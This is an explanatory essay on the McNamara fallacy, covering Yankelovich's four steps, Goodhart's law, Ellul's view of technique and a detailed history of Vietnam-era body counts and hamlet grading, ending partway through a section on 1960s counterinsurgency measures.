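# The McNamara fallacy: when what can be measured takes the place of chosen ends

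## What is the McNamara fallacy, and what has it to do with efficient methods?

The McNamara fallacy is the error of basing decisions on what is easy to measure and treating the rest as unimportant, or even as unreal. It is named after Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, and its standard example is the count of enemy dead that American commanders used to judge progress in the Vietnam War. Daniel Yankelovich, an American opinion researcher, coined the term in 1971 for an audience of marketing executives. Writers on medicine, education and management have since taken it up, most of them as a warning about bad management. The fallacy also bears on the question, in the philosophy of technology, of how people can settle on the most efficient way of doing something when nobody has decided what it is for.

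McNamara built his career on quantitative analysis. He studied economics and philosophy at Berkeley and business at Harvard, and during the Second World War he served in Statistical Control, a team that applied data to military logistics. According to MIT Technology Review, the armed forces had not known the type, quantity or location of their spare aircraft parts, and more efficient procurement of armaments alone saved $3.6 billion in 1943. McNamara and other members of the team then joined the Ford Motor Company, where he became president in November 1960. He left within weeks for the Pentagon. There, according to the US Department of Defense's official biography, *Robert S. McNamara*, he based major decisions about forces and weapons on systems analysis, which breaks a complex problem into parts and studies each by whatever method suits it. He believed the country could afford whatever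 its security required but still had to apply "strict standards of effectiveness and efficiency" to the spending. He resigned chiefly because the Vietnam War had disillusioned him, and went on to run the World Bank.

On paper, McNamara's method began with ends. Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, two of its main practitioners, described the budgeting system at its centre as a search for "explicit measures of national need and adequacy". Yankelovich objected to how such a search treats needs that have no measure.

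### The four steps

Yankelovich had seen this happen at Ford, as Jono recounts in *The McNamara Fallacy*. In McNamara's time there, Yankelovich gave the company research on small cars that included both demographic figures and findings about what the cars meant to people. During assessment, the findings about meaning dropped out, while the demographic figures, which were less significant, remained.

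He later set out the error as a sequence, with a verdict on each step:

1. Measure whatever is easy to measure. This, he said, is "okay as far as it goes".
2. Disregard what is hard to measure, or give it an arbitrary number. This is "artificial and misleading".
3. Presume that what is hard to measure is not very important. "This is blindness."
4. Say that what is hard to measure does not exist. "This is suicide."

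Yankelovich did not object to counting, or even to the first step, which is to start with what is easy to count. He ran a research firm and made his living by measurement, and he praised McNamara as "a brilliant and dedicated man".

The first step can be harmless. Suppose the worth of an option is M + U, where M is the part that someone has measured and U is the rest. Ranking the options by M alone gives the right order if U is about the same for all of them, or if it differs by less than the lead in M. The ranking fails when the option that leads on M trails on U by more than its lead. The figures for M don't show which is the case, so someone has to examine U by other means, and the second step is the decision not to. The alternative Yankelovich mentioned there, giving U an arbitrary number, may be worse than leaving a blank, since a blank at least reminds the reader that something is missing.

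The second step is something people do, while the third and fourth are things they believe. Yankelovich's definition of the fallacy allows for either. He said that when you face a problem full of intangibles, you measure only the parts that are easy to quantify, either because the others are difficult to measure or because you assume they cannot matter much. A manager can therefore commit the fallacy without holding any false belief about what is important. She may sincerely say that her staff's morale matters, and then decide from a spreadsheet that has no column for it. Yankelovich called it "a short, fatal step" from admitting that some things will not go into a computer to deciding to "forget about the intangibles".

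### Where the passage comes from

Copies of the four steps give different sources. Stavrow's *The McNamara Fallacy* credits *Corporate Priorities*, a 1972 Yankelovich study of the demands facing business. Today in Science History's *Daniel Yankelovich Quotes* cites the article "Interpreting the New Life Styles", in the magazine *Sales Management* for 15 November 1971. A third possible source is *The New Odds*, a speech Yankelovich gave on 15 October 1971 at a marketing conference of the Sales Executives Club of New York.

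The speech is the earliest version, and some outside evidence supports its date. Zornow (1971), in *The Meaning of Marketing*, spoke to the same club on the same day as president of Kodak, so the club does seem to have held a marketing event then. Nason and Armstrong (1972), in *Role Conflict*, cited a Yankelovich speech to the club by way of the *Wall Street Journal* of 24 November 1971, but only for its figures on the public's falling confidence in business, and that may have been a different speech. The most likely history is a talk in October, a magazine version a month later, and repetition after that. In the speech, the second step is to disregard what can't be "easily" measured. The magazine version drops the word "easily", which makes the step sound more excusable.

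The idea is a little older than the name. The historian David Hackett Fischer wrote of a "quantitative fallacy" in *Historians' Fallacies* (1970), and many writers now treat the two terms as one. Kelleher (2021), in *‘McNamara's’ and Other Fallacies in Dentistry*, credits Charles Handy, an Anglo-Irish management writer and author of *The Empty Raincoat* (1994), with popularising McNamara's name. The phrase passed from management into medicine, where O’Mahony (2017) applied it to hospital mortality data, targets in Britain's National Health Service and quality assurance, and summed it up as "if it cannot be measured, it is not important".

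That summary gives only Yankelovich's third step. Kelleher's definition departs further from the original. In it, somebody measures an unimportant thing and wrongly claims that it is a valid surrogate for an important one. A number that stands in for an end it captures only partly is a proxy. Bad proxies are common, but Yankelovich's fallacy does not require one. The people who kept Ford's demographic figures could have stopped discussing what a small car meant to its buyer without ever claiming that age and income stood in for that meaning.

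### How Goodhart's law differs

Because it involves surrogates, the fallacy also resembles Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Nautilus' *Are Healthcare Metrics Hurting Healthcare* gives the example of the old tax on windows. Larger houses tended to have more windows, and windows were easy to count, so their number was at first a reasonable guide to the size of a house. Then owners bricked some of them up to pay less tax. The tax authorities in this example still wanted to tax people by the size of their houses, and they had picked a sensible proxy, but it failed because money depended on it.

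Jono's bicycle example shows the reverse. Any shop can put a bike's weight on a label, but handling, reliability and ease of maintenance are hard to report and compare. A buyer who ranks the bikes in a shop by weight and ignores these other qualities commits the McNamara fallacy, even if every label is accurate and no manufacturer has made its bikes lighter in response.

The McNamara fallacy concerns which things people measure and heed, while Goodhart's law concerns what happens to a measure once people are under pressure to improve it. The body count in Vietnam encourages confusion between the two, because critics have cited it as an example of both. The difference matters because the obvious cure for the fallacy is more measurement. In a 2000 interview, Yankelovich recalled Senator Moynihan's remark that what counts in American politics is what is measured, and added that Moynihan and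 others deplored the lack of social indicators to set beside the economic ones. New indicators would draw attention to neglected matters, but they would also give people new numbers to game. *En-risk to de-risk*, a 2025 paper on measuring how ready people are to accept new medical technologies, says that quantification may ease the McNamara fallacy but also risks triggering Goodhart's law. Careful design of the measure can reduce the second danger, but anyone who treats the two as a single problem is likely to make one worse while fixing the other.

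### Ellul and the automatic choice of methods

Seventeen years before Yankelovich's talk, the French sociologist and historian of law Jacques Ellul made a much larger claim about the place of calculation in modern life. His subject was *technique*, which includes machines but also every other method that people have worked out rationally for the sake of efficiency, in any field of human activity. A filing system and an athlete's training schedule are both technique in this sense. Ellul (1954), in *The Technological Society*, included sections on organisation, propaganda, vocational guidance, sport and medicine.

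Ellul held that one feature of modern technique is the automatism of technical choice, meaning that the most efficient method prevails without people really choosing among methods. *Characteristics of Modern Technique (1)*, an extract from the book's second chapter, sets two conditions for this. People must first have "measured and calculated mathematically" everything involved, so that the method is satisfactory from the rational point of view. The method must also be "manifestly the most efficient" in practice, compared with all those used so far or competing with it. Once both conditions hold, the technical movement directs itself. In surgery, for example, Ellul argued that once surgeons can perform an operation that used to be impossible, the operation is no longer a matter of choice. In his view, the person who seems to choose is only "a device for recording effects and results", and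 a machine could do the same job.

Ellul accepted that somebody signs the order for new equipment, but argued that this person has nothing left to decide. If the figures show that one method is more efficient than the others, the only question is whether to accept the figures. On his account, a person who prefers a slower method for her own reasons will not hold out for long. His thesis of automatism applies only to modern conditions. The Greeks, he wrote, could have drawn practical applications from their science but deliberately declined to because of their idea of a good life.

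Measurement seems to matter a lot here, judging by another passage of the book, in which Ellul compares material techniques with magic. Choosing between two axes is fairly simple because the result "can readily be seen". Nobody can be sure of the result with magic, because a rite may aim at a purely spiritual effect, or at a material one over many years. When a rite fails, people tend to blame the magician and keep the rite. Ellul gives this as one reason why tools improve over the generations and spells do not. If he is right, a method can win automatically only where people can see and compare results. Otherwise, they keep arguing or carry on as before.

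### Efficient at what?

The standard objection to automatism is that no method can be the most efficient until someone has specified the output. Efficiency is the ratio of a specified output to a specified cost. The axe that fells a tree fastest may be clumsy for splitting kindling. A new operation may add months to a patient's life but take away most of the comfort in them. Operations researchers, who calculate the best methods, start by writing an "objective function", a formula that relates activities to the quantity someone wants to increase. They can then use mathematics to find the best plan under that formula, but not to choose the formula.

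McNamara's Pentagon had a dispute of roughly this kind. He believed that a single new fighter, the TFX, could best meet the needs of both the Navy and the Air Force, and he awarded the contract on grounds of cost-effectiveness and efficiency. According to the US Department of Defense, the chiefs of both services had wanted separate aircraft and a different contractor. The plane proved hard to adapt for the Navy, which dropped its version in 1968, but the Air Force was still flying the type two decades after McNamara's decision. The program also had cost overruns and crashes, so it is not a clean test. Still, the services disagreed partly about what the aircraft had to do, which a calculation of efficiency has to take as given.

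In a simpler invented example, two clinics cost the same to run. Clinic A sees 40 patients a day, and half of them recover. Clinic B sees 30, and 80 per cent of them recover. A is a third more efficient if the output is patients seen (40 against 30), but B is a fifth more efficient if the output is recoveries (24 against 20). All the figures are known and correct, so Ellul's first condition is fully met, but they don't settle which clinic has the better method.

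Even if we count both outputs, someone still has to decide how much each is worth. Suppose each patient seen is worth *s* and each recovery is worth an additional *r*. Clinic A then scores 40*s* + 20*r* and clinic B scores 30*s* + 24*r*, so B scores higher exactly when *r* is more than two and a half times *s*. Deciding whether it is requires a judgement about what clinics are for, which more data on either clinic cannot provide.

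Even if Ellul's critics are right about the ratio, it does not follow that anybody chose an end. Their objection usually stops at the ratio, which they take to show that people must have chosen an end before they could choose anything by its efficiency. Ellul, who denied that technique has ends at all, would not have accepted the objection in this form.

Suppose one director runs both clinics and, after thinking it over, decides to aim for recoveries. Recovery is then a chosen end, one that people have settled on by deliberation and could state and defend. The number of patients seen could also be a chosen end, for instance in an epidemic, when the aim is to examine as many people as possible. Now suppose nobody thinks it over. Every evening, the appointment book gives the number of patients seen with no extra work. Counting recoveries would require defining recovery, telephoning each patient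 some weeks later, and allowing for those who would have got better anyway. So the monthly report includes only the number of patients seen. The funder uses that number to compare the clinics, and B adopts A's way of working. Four fewer people a day would then recover at B than before, even though everyone concerned might still say that a clinic exists to make people well.

In such a case the number of patients seen would be a default end, meaning an end that governs decisions because a measure of it was at hand, without anyone having chosen it. This is close to what the political theorist Langdon Winner called reverse adaptation, the adjusting of ends to fit the means available. A default end would supply the output that Ellul's critics say is missing, and his automatism would survive in a changed form. But a critic could answer that whoever designed the report, or the funder who accepted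 it, did choose the end, and that calling it a default only excuses them. Which description fits depends on whether anyone in real organisations chooses between patients seen and recoveries and, if nobody does, whether the ease of counting patients settles the matter.

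## What did American forces count in Vietnam, and what did the counting do?

American commanders came to Vietnam used to measuring progress by captured ground, which had served them well in Europe. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), a history of how the Army judged its progress, opens with the Normandy landings of June 1944, where captured ground was the most visible sign of success. A general could look at the front line on a map each evening and see whether it had moved. When the advance stalled in July, the Allies counted hedgerows, which did little for morale but showed how far they had advanced. They also counted dead and captured Germans, but killing the enemy and taking territory went together, and both led to victory.

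In Vietnam, the United States was trying to preserve the South Vietnamese government, which on paper already held the land that American troops were fighting over. There was no front line to move. In Operation Attleboro, in the autumn of 1966, 21 American and South Vietnamese infantry battalions, supported by 12,000 tons of bombs, fought a division of the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents of the south. Daddis uses the operation to show how fleeting the gains from such battles were. Much of the Viet Cong's power came from their political organisation in the villages, which American commanders overlooked while they hunted for enemy units.

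The easiest substitute to count was the Americans' own activity. *The War in Numbers* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge history of the war, points out that officials recorded how many fortified hamlets they had built and how many goods they had supplied, but not whether the government had grown stronger against the insurgents. In 1964, according to a Vietnamese officer who commanded the coastal patrols, American advisers began to judge his force by the number of fishing boats it searched each month. Without needing to falsify anything, patrols raised their count by going where boats were most crowded together, and they neglected waters where they were more likely to find the Viet Cong.

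Each service favoured different measures. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, list the Army's as the enemy body count, the days battalions spent on operations, the ammunition used and the ratio of enemy to American dead. The Air Force preferred sorties flown and tons of bombs dropped. The Marines, who put more effort into development projects and village security, kept figures on that work. Of these measures, the body count was the most plausible measure of results, because the Army's strategy of attrition aimed to kill enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them.

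### From the battlefield to the headquarters total

A body count began with a firefight, an artillery barrage or an air strike. After a firefight, troops had to search the ground for bodies, but often they could not because they were still under fire. The other side also carried off its dead when it could. If the troops reported honestly, their first figure was therefore likely to be too low.

Someone also had to decide which of the dead were enemy fighters. Many Viet Cong fought part-time near the villages where they lived, and soldiers could not easily tell them from their neighbours. Some officers counted civilians killed in crossfire as enemy troops. In free-fire zones, where the rules let soldiers fire at anyone, official reports did not distinguish civilian from enemy dead.

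The figure then went up the chain of command by radio, and the people receiving it wanted a number whether or not one existed. *The War in Numbers* reprints an account of these calls by Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led American forces in the 1991 war against Iraq. When he said he did not know the body count, the caller told him to make one up. Eventually he would say 250 "just to get them off your back". *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V* (Askonas, 2017) reports that some officers also counted the same dead twice.

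Askonas holds, however, that artillery and bombing accounted for more of the reported dead than small infantry patrols did, and that the assessments of those deaths were more controlled and more conservative. But *The War in Numbers* notes that the Americans could seldom inspect a target area afterwards and count bodies, so these figures were estimates, even if staff made them cautiously.

All the figures ended up at Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the American headquarters in Saigon. For every 100 known dead, its staff added 28 losses, rising to 35 by 1967, to allow for wounded men who would die later or be permanently disabled. Some allowance made sense, but it also inflated false reports, so a battalion that invented 100 dead in 1967 added 135 to the enemy's recorded losses.

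Officers had strong personal reasons to report a high body count, since a low one could hurt their chances of promotion. Askonas notes that field commands generally lasted six or twelve months, whereas rebuilding a district or winning support for a government takes far longer. An officer who did this work well might leave before the results showed, and his successor would get the credit. The body count was the one measure he could reliably raise during his tour, by seeking out combat.

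Some superiors pressed commanders bluntly for body counts. Douglas Kinnard, an Army officer who later became a political scientist, overheard a colonel tell a general that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find. The general replied that brigade commanders were not hard to find, according to the obituary *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013). But Frederick Weyand, who commanded the 25th Infantry Division, told an interviewer quoted by HistoryNet that he didn't know his division's body count and "didn't care a hell of a lot". The pressure on a battalion commander must have depended a good deal on who was above him.

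### Operation Speedy Express

Julian Ewell cared very much about the body count. He commanded the Ninth Infantry Division for most of Operation Speedy Express, which ran from December 1968 to May 1969 in the crowded, rice-growing Mekong Delta. American officials wanted to bring the Delta's people under the Saigon government's control while peace talks got under way in Paris. *A My Lai a Month* (Turse, 2008) gives the division's results as 10,899 enemy dead, 267 American dead and 748 captured weapons. That is about 41 enemy dead for each American killed, and nearly 15 for each weapon captured.

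The last figure is suspicious because units could invent bodies more easily than captured weapons. A soldier from the division, who signed himself "Concerned Sergeant", explained this in an anonymous 1970 letter to the Army's chief of staff. He wrote that a unit had to hand in any weapon it reported capturing, so units would claim that bullets had destroyed the weapons or that the weapons had fallen into a canal or paddy field, even in the dry season, when many of the canals and all of the paddies were dry.

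In 1971, two *Newsweek* reporters, Kevin Buckley and Alex Shimkin, asked MACV about the ratio. MACV replied that many of the dead were guerrillas without weapons. It also confirmed that helicopter units had inflicted a high percentage of the casualties and that a high percentage had occurred at night. Troops might well fail to collect a rifle under those conditions. The ratio therefore has at least three possible explanations: the reported dead were civilians, they never existed, or they were fighters whose weapons were left where they fell.

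Witnesses and hospital records support the first. William Taylor, a major in the division, was flying over rice fields with Colonel Ira Hunt, Ewell's deputy, when the door gunner opened fire on people below. Hunt reported two dead Viet Cong. When Taylor later asked how he knew, Hunt said they were wearing black pajamas, which Taylor had thought were farm workers' clothes. Buckley and Shimkin found that the hospital at Ben Tre, which served one small part of the Delta, had treated 1,882 civilians with war injuries during the operation, and that American fire had caused 76 per cent of the injuries.

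One American official told the reporters that as many as 5,000 of the dead were civilians. The Army's Inspector General later put civilian casualties at 5,000 to 7,000. If all of them died and were included in the body count, they made up between 46 and 64 per cent of it. The share could be lower, because "casualties" can include the wounded and some of the civilian dead may never have been counted. Ewell and Hunt wrote in 1974 that the charge of an obsession with body count was "not true". Hunt told Turse in 2006 that he found it unbelievable that soldiers would shoot innocent people just to raise a number.

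The sergeant's account of responsibility is more complicated than Hunt's denial suggests. "Nobody ever gave direct orders to 'shoot civilians' that I know of," he wrote, but he said the results were the same as if somebody had. He blamed commanders who were "riding us all the time to get a big body count". A veteran who reviewed the letter for the Army's lawyers found this believable. He thought that where leave and decorations depended on the count, the pressure to kill indiscriminately, or at least to report every dead Vietnamese as an enemy, would be "practically irresistible".

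The campaign was meant to win control of the Delta's population. Killing a farmer hindered that aim but improved the division's figures. According to Askonas, the operation undid years of work by the officials in charge of pacification (the effort to bring the countryside under government control), and they were furious. The Army promoted Ewell to a larger command in April 1969, before the operation ended.

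### Was the national total wrong?

Many of the generals thought the counts were unreliable. In 1974, Kinnard sent 60 questions to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam, and promised them anonymity. Frank Jones of the US Army War College reports that 64 per cent replied, or about 110 men. Of these, 61 per cent said that body counts were "often inflated", and 55 per cent called the ratio of enemy to American dead a "misleading device to estimate progress". History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* quotes harsher comments. One general said that many commanders made false reports "to prevent their own relief", meaning their removal from command. Another wondered how many American soldiers had died on missions to count bodies.

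Kinnard later told the *Washington Post* that 61 per cent had called the count "grossly exaggerated". That is stronger than the wording Jones gives from the book, because a count that is often inflated may not be inflated by much. The survey is also limited because more than a third of the generals didn't answer, and those who did were looking back on a war that had gone badly. But they had little to gain from saying, even anonymously, that their own Army's reports were false.

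Askonas accepts that the field reports were bad but defends the total. He argues that, given what historians now know about North Vietnamese losses, MACV's estimates do not seem to have been off by more than 15 or 20 per cent. *The War in Numbers*, published seven years later, reaches a similar view for a different reason. It argues that more than half of the communist soldiers who died did so where nobody on the American side could count them: under bombardment, from disease, or in fights after which their comrades took the bodies away. It concludes that these missed deaths at least roughly balanced the ones the Americans made up.

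False claims, including civilians and bodies counted twice, can offset the enemy dead whom soldiers missed, so the total can be right even when both errors are large. Suppose that 100 enemy soldiers die and the Americans can count only 50 of them. An honest report of 50, plus MACV's allowance of 35 per cent, comes to about 68. For the total to reach 100, units in the field have to report 74 bodies, of which 24 are false. If *The War in Numbers* is right about the uncounted dead, the total could be accurate only because many reports included false claims.

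Askonas could be right, but the records are too poor to establish whether the count was accurate. The American figure for communist soldiers killed from 1965 to 1972 is 851,000. The Vietnamese government has given its losses for the whole war as 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing, which does not obviously contradict the American figure, but numbers rounded to the nearest 100,000 are probably rough estimates. Other official figures leave more room for doubt. The US Defense Department's total for 1965 to 1974 was 950,765, and its own officials thought it should be reduced by 30 per cent. Vietnam's defence ministry has reported 849,018 military dead between 1955 and 1975, about a third of them outside combat. That leaves some 566,000 combat deaths, or 866,000 if 300,000 missing all died fighting. The Defense Department's total is nearly 70 per cent higher than the first figure and about 10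 per cent higher than the second.

Even a correct total would not have made the count reliable for comparing officers with one another, the use that mattered most to them. Suppose one battalion kills 100 enemy soldiers but finds and reports only 40, while another kills 50 and reports 110. Their combined total of 150 is correct, but a general who uses the count to decide promotions will promote the wrong commander. How many dead a unit missed depended on the terrain and on how much it relied on artillery, while how many it invented depended on its officers. Nothing made the two numbers match within a unit, or from one month to the next.

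Attrition also required an estimate of how many enemy soldiers were still alive, and MACV's estimates of those were, if anything, worse. Its number for guerrillas and militia stayed at 112,760 from May 1966 until October 1967. This was the kind of arbitrary number Yankelovich described, despite its apparent precision. During 1967, analysts' lowest defensible estimates put the total for all categories well over 400,000, but MACV had already given the press a figure of 297,000. Its two top generals suggested leaving the militias out. In October, the official total fell to 235,852, although the figures for some of the remaining categories had gone up. The following January, as the communists began the Tet Offensive, MACV listed 55,744 men in North Vietnamese units in the south. By July, it admitted that there had been 93,501.

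### Grading the hamlets

The Americans did try to measure the end itself, or something close to it, with the Hamlet Evaluation System. Introduced in 1967, it graded nearly every hamlet in South Vietnam by how firmly the government controlled it and what the government did for the people there. An A meant the government had all but eliminated the Viet Cong and was providing services such as schools and health care. B and C meant reasonably secure control. In a D hamlet the Viet Cong had a strong presence at night, in an E hamlet they dominated the night, and a separate grade, VC, marked hamlets they plainly controlled. The figures below come from the hamlet totals in *The War in Numbers*.

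| | A | B or C | D, E or VC |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1967 | 1% | 38% | 60% |
| January 1968 | 2% | 43% | 55% |
| May 1968 | 2% | 39% | 60% |
| January 1969 | 2% | 58% | 40% |
| January 1970 | 4% | 77% | 19% |

The system had some of the same weaknesses as the body count. American and Vietnamese officers could influence the grades of the areas they were responsible for, and good grades helped their careers. The Saigon government sometimes failed to recognise a hamlet that the Viet Cong controlled completely, so it dropped out of the totals. Other hamlets went ungraded, mostly because the people responsible for assessing them had not done so. There were 1,668 of these in January 1969. If all of them were insecure, the share of hamlets graded C or better was 53 per cent rather than the 60 per cent in the table.

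Even so, *The War in Numbers* judges the grades more realistic than the body count or the estimates of enemy strength. The grades fell after the Tet Offensive, as they should have, and very few hamlets ever received an A. Under a policy known as "fast-and-thin", the government had preferred to gain at least superficial control of as many hamlets as possible before strengthening its hold on any. This was a quick way to increase the number of Cs, though it is unclear whether the officials who set the policy had the grades in mind.

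At first, American district advisers graded each hamlet on their own judgement. Two studies in 1968 showed that the grades did not always match conditions in the hamlets, so the United States hired a consulting firm to design a more objective system. From July 1969, advisers and their staff answered 169 questions about each hamlet, some monthly and the rest quarterly, and a mainframe computer turned the answers into a grade.

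Dell and Querubin reconstructed how it did so. The program sorted most of the questions into 19 topics. For each topic, it started by treating the five grades from A to E as equally likely, then updated their probabilities with each answer by Bayes's rule. The rule multiplies each grade's probability by the chance that a hamlet of that grade would give that answer, then rescales the results to add up to one. In an invented example, a "yes" to whether the Viet Cong had stayed out of the hamlet that month has a 90 per cent chance in an A hamlet, 80 in a B, 50 in a C, 20 in a D and 10 in an E. One "yes" then makes the probabilities, from A to E, 0.36, 0.32, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.04. With 5 points for an A, 4 for a B and so on down to 1 for an E, the expected score is 3.88.

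The computer then rounded this to a 4, or B. It combined the 19 rounded scores two or three at a time until one grade was left. When it combined two, it averaged them and rounded down. Scores of 4.7 and 4.49 on two topics therefore produced a B, while 4.7 and 4.5 produced an A.

Officers supplied the probabilities in the formula for at least one of the topics. The designers sent them a survey that began "you have been selected to participate in the design of a Bayesian processor". Their answers varied widely, so the designers threw out the most extreme and averaged the rest. Large changes in a hamlet's score tracked real changes in its security, according to Dell and Querubin, but the exact cutoff between an A and a B was arbitrary.

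### Bombing on either side of a rounding line

Air Force planners used the overall grade, along with other information such as enemy movements and the position of friendly troops, to choose where to bomb. They once had to answer a detailed set of questions before assigning an aircraft, but as the air war grew, the Air Force shortened this process so that planners could assign more aircraft. Dell and Querubin explain in a shorter account of their research that planners saw only the rounded grades. The computer did not print or save the underlying scores.

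That gave Dell and Querubin something close to an experiment. It is usually hard to tell what bombing does to a village, because air forces bomb places where the enemy is already active. But a hamlet just below a rounding line was almost the same as one just above it, apart from its grade. Dell and Querubin recalculated the lost scores from the original answers and compared hamlets close to the lines. In the quarter after the grading, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near homes was 5.4 percentage points higher in hamlets just below a line than in those just above, against an average of 28 per cent. The two groups had looked alike beforehand. In 1969, when the computer calculated grades but nobody sent them to planners, falling below a line made no difference to bombing. The researchers found no sign that the grade directly affected where ground troops went.

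Bombing made the hamlets less secure. Compared with no strikes, the average level of bombing raised the probability that a village had an active Viet Cong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, when the sample average was 38 per cent. These squads consisted of local people, so the increase didn't come only from fighters moving in from elsewhere. Bombing also raised the probability that the Viet Cong's political organisation was active by 25 points. It lowered the probability that the government regularly collected taxes by 25 points and the probability of access to a primary school by 16 points.

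Strikes made a hamlet less secure, which tended to lower its score the next quarter, and the lower score made further strikes more likely. Planners who trusted the scores would have seen a hamlet that kept getting worse and seemed to need even more force.

The estimated effects are large but imprecise. Based on the standard error, the 95 per cent confidence interval for guerrilla squads is roughly 5 to 49 points, and an estimated rise of 9 points in Viet Cong attacks falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The results apply only to hamlets that planners bombed because of the grade. Planners would have bombed important targets on which they had detailed intelligence whatever the grade, and those strikes may have worked better. About four-fifths of the hamlets in the comparison were near the line between A and B or between B and C, so the study provides little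 evidence about the least secure places.

The evidence on security may also be biased, because most of it came from the same questionnaire as the grades. An adviser might have reported more Viet Cong activity to justify a strike, or less to show that one had worked. Dell and Querubin checked the results against military records and opinion surveys by Vietnamese interviewers, and found a similar pattern, though the surveys covered far fewer hamlets.

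They also compared neighbouring hamlets on either side of the boundary between an Army region and a Marine region. Hamlets on the Marine side had fewer Viet Cong attacks, and their residents thought better of the Americans and of their own government. This fits the idea that the Marines did better because they worked on, and counted, different things from the Army. But the two services also differed in doctrine, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of doctrine from the effect of measurement.

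Over the course of the war, bombing raised the number of Viet Cong dead that the armed forces recorded near a hamlet but did not change the number of American dead. Dell and Querubin conclude little from this about how many insurgents died, because the counts included civilians and invented deaths. A commander at the time had no such reason for caution, and the bombing looked successful on both the body count and the ratio of enemy to American dead in the same places where it was helping the Viet Cong to recruit.

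## Did the body count shape the strategy, or the strategy the body count?

A bad measure can mislead people about their progress without changing their aim. The Vietnam War is an example of a default end, and not just of poor figures, only if the body count helped to make killing the aim.

Perhaps the generals chose attrition first, then counted bodies because they had no other way to track its progress. If so, the count should have become important when attrition did, and become less important when the strategy changed. Or perhaps the counting came first. The mission was both military and political, the military side produced clearer numbers, and effort shifted towards it. In that case, we should find officers pursuing the count even when they doubted attrition or had orders to do something else. Daddis argues instead that American leaders never ranked their objectives, so their staffs measured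 everything. If he is right, we should find many figures and few decisions that depended on them.

### Losses and replacements

William Westmoreland, who commanded MACV from 1964 to 1968, hoped to reach what Americans called the crossover point, at which the enemy would lose soldiers faster than it could replace them. To tell whether they had reached it, the Americans had to estimate enemy losses. As Westmoreland's chief intelligence officer put it, "To obtain the attrition rate, enemy bodies had to be counted."

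But a body count doesn't measure *R*. MACV estimated that enemy strength in South Vietnam grew by 52,000 between January and August 1966, to 282,000, even though it put enemy deaths in the first half of the year at 57,000. If these figures were right, about 109,000 new men had joined the enemy's forces in that time. Some of the increase may have come from analysts finding units they had previously missed, but nothing in the figures indicated that the crossover was getting closer.

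The Americans did not fully control *L* either. Daddis cites a study by the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office, which found that the communists lost large numbers of men only when they decided to stand and fight. An Army report found that the communists had started 88 per cent of the fighting. They could therefore keep their losses bearable, however many patrols the Americans sent out.

Attrition also depended on an assumption about the enemy's will. Mueller (1980), in *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam*, argues that American leaders expected the communists to give up once they had suffered enough, even if they still had men to send. There were reasons to expect this that had nothing to do with how easy it was to count the dead. The United States was not trying to overthrow the government in Hanoi, which could stop fighting in the south and survive. Communist guerrillas had lost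 in Greece, Malaya and the Philippines, and the Korean War had ended in a negotiated return to roughly the old border. Mueller considers the assumption a reasonable mistake, though he finds that the communists accepted losses almost without precedent in modern history for the size of their population.

The Korean War also shows that the body count did not depend on McNamara, systems analysis or a guerrilla enemy. *Body counts and "success" in the Vietnam and Korean Wars* (Gartner and Myers, 1994) compares the two conflicts. In the first year in Korea, the armies moved up and down the peninsula, and a map showed who was winning. From the spring of 1951, the war was no longer mainly about taking ground. According to History News Network, the body count dates from these later years, when the two sides had settled into a stalemate. McNamara was then at Ford, and the enemy was a conventional army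 holding a front line.

This fits the idea that a strategy of attrition calls for counting the enemy's dead. Another possible explanation is that the map had stopped showing progress and headquarters wanted a number that still could. The comparison shows that Americans turned to body counts when the character of the war changed, but not which explanation is right.

### Six goals for 1966

In February 1966, President Johnson met the leaders of South Vietnam in Honolulu. He talked mostly about social and economic reform, which officials called the "other war". McNamara and Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, gave Westmoreland a memorandum with six goals for the year:

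- increase the population living in secure areas by 10 per cent
- increase the critical roads and railways open for use by 20 per cent
- increase the destruction of enemy base areas by 30 per cent
- pacify another 235,000 people
- defend the political and population centres under government control
- by the end of the year, inflict losses as fast as the enemy could put men into the field.

Four of these goals came with a figure, but attrition did not. If officials had simply drifted towards whatever had a number, they would more likely have favoured population security than attrition.

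Westmoreland himself gave priority to attrition, and explained why by comparing South Vietnam to a house. Guerrillas and political organisers were termites eating the foundations, while the larger communist units were "bully boys" waiting nearby with crowbars. American troops had to keep the bully boys away before anyone could deal with the termites. He saw killing as a means of making the population secure, and intended to turn to pacification once attrition had worked.

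Westmoreland also heard the case against this strategy. In March 1966, a study for the Army's chief of staff concluded that the United States had to win the war in the villages. Victor Krulak, a senior Marine general, told McNamara that the number of Viet Cong killed "can be a dubious index of success" if the killing devastated friendly areas. The Marines were already putting small units into villages to live and work alongside local militia. Westmoreland replied that doing this across the country would take too many troops and leave the enemy's larger units free to attack. He may have been wrong, but he had considered an alternative and could defend his choice. McNamara and Rusk endorsed it, and according to Daddis, neither McNamara nor the Joint Chiefs told Westmoreland of any reservations in Washington until mid-October.

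The decision to pursue attrition therefore looks deliberate, but MACV's later conduct is harder to explain if the body count was just a tool for carrying it out. In June, MACV's monthly report showed the secure population growing by only 0.1 per cent, or about 15,700 people. A mid-year conference revealed that MACV had met none of the six goals. The admiral in charge of Pacific Command did not expect it to meet the attrition goal by December. People who count to find out whether a plan is working should at least reconsider the plan when it isn't. MACV changed neither its strategy nor its measures that year, and its intelligence chief predicted decisive results by mid-1967.

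### Counting before attrition

Americans in Saigon counted enemy dead for years before they spoke of a crossover point. Lionel McGarr, who led the military advisers from 1960 to 1962, had his intelligence officer report on incidents, weapons and people killed, partly to keep his staff "on their toes".

Other measures were available. At a conference in Washington in April 1962, David Galula, a French officer who had fought insurgents in Algeria, recommended tracking how many people volunteered for the government's forces and how much information civilians willingly offered. Edward Lansdale, a counterinsurgency specialist at the Pentagon, proposed asking what villagers thought of the troops and what they risked by giving information. When McNamara visited South Vietnam in May, MACV showed him the percentages of land and population that each side controlled. McNamara preferred such figures to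 anything subjective, even though these showed the government controlling only 18.1 per cent of the population.

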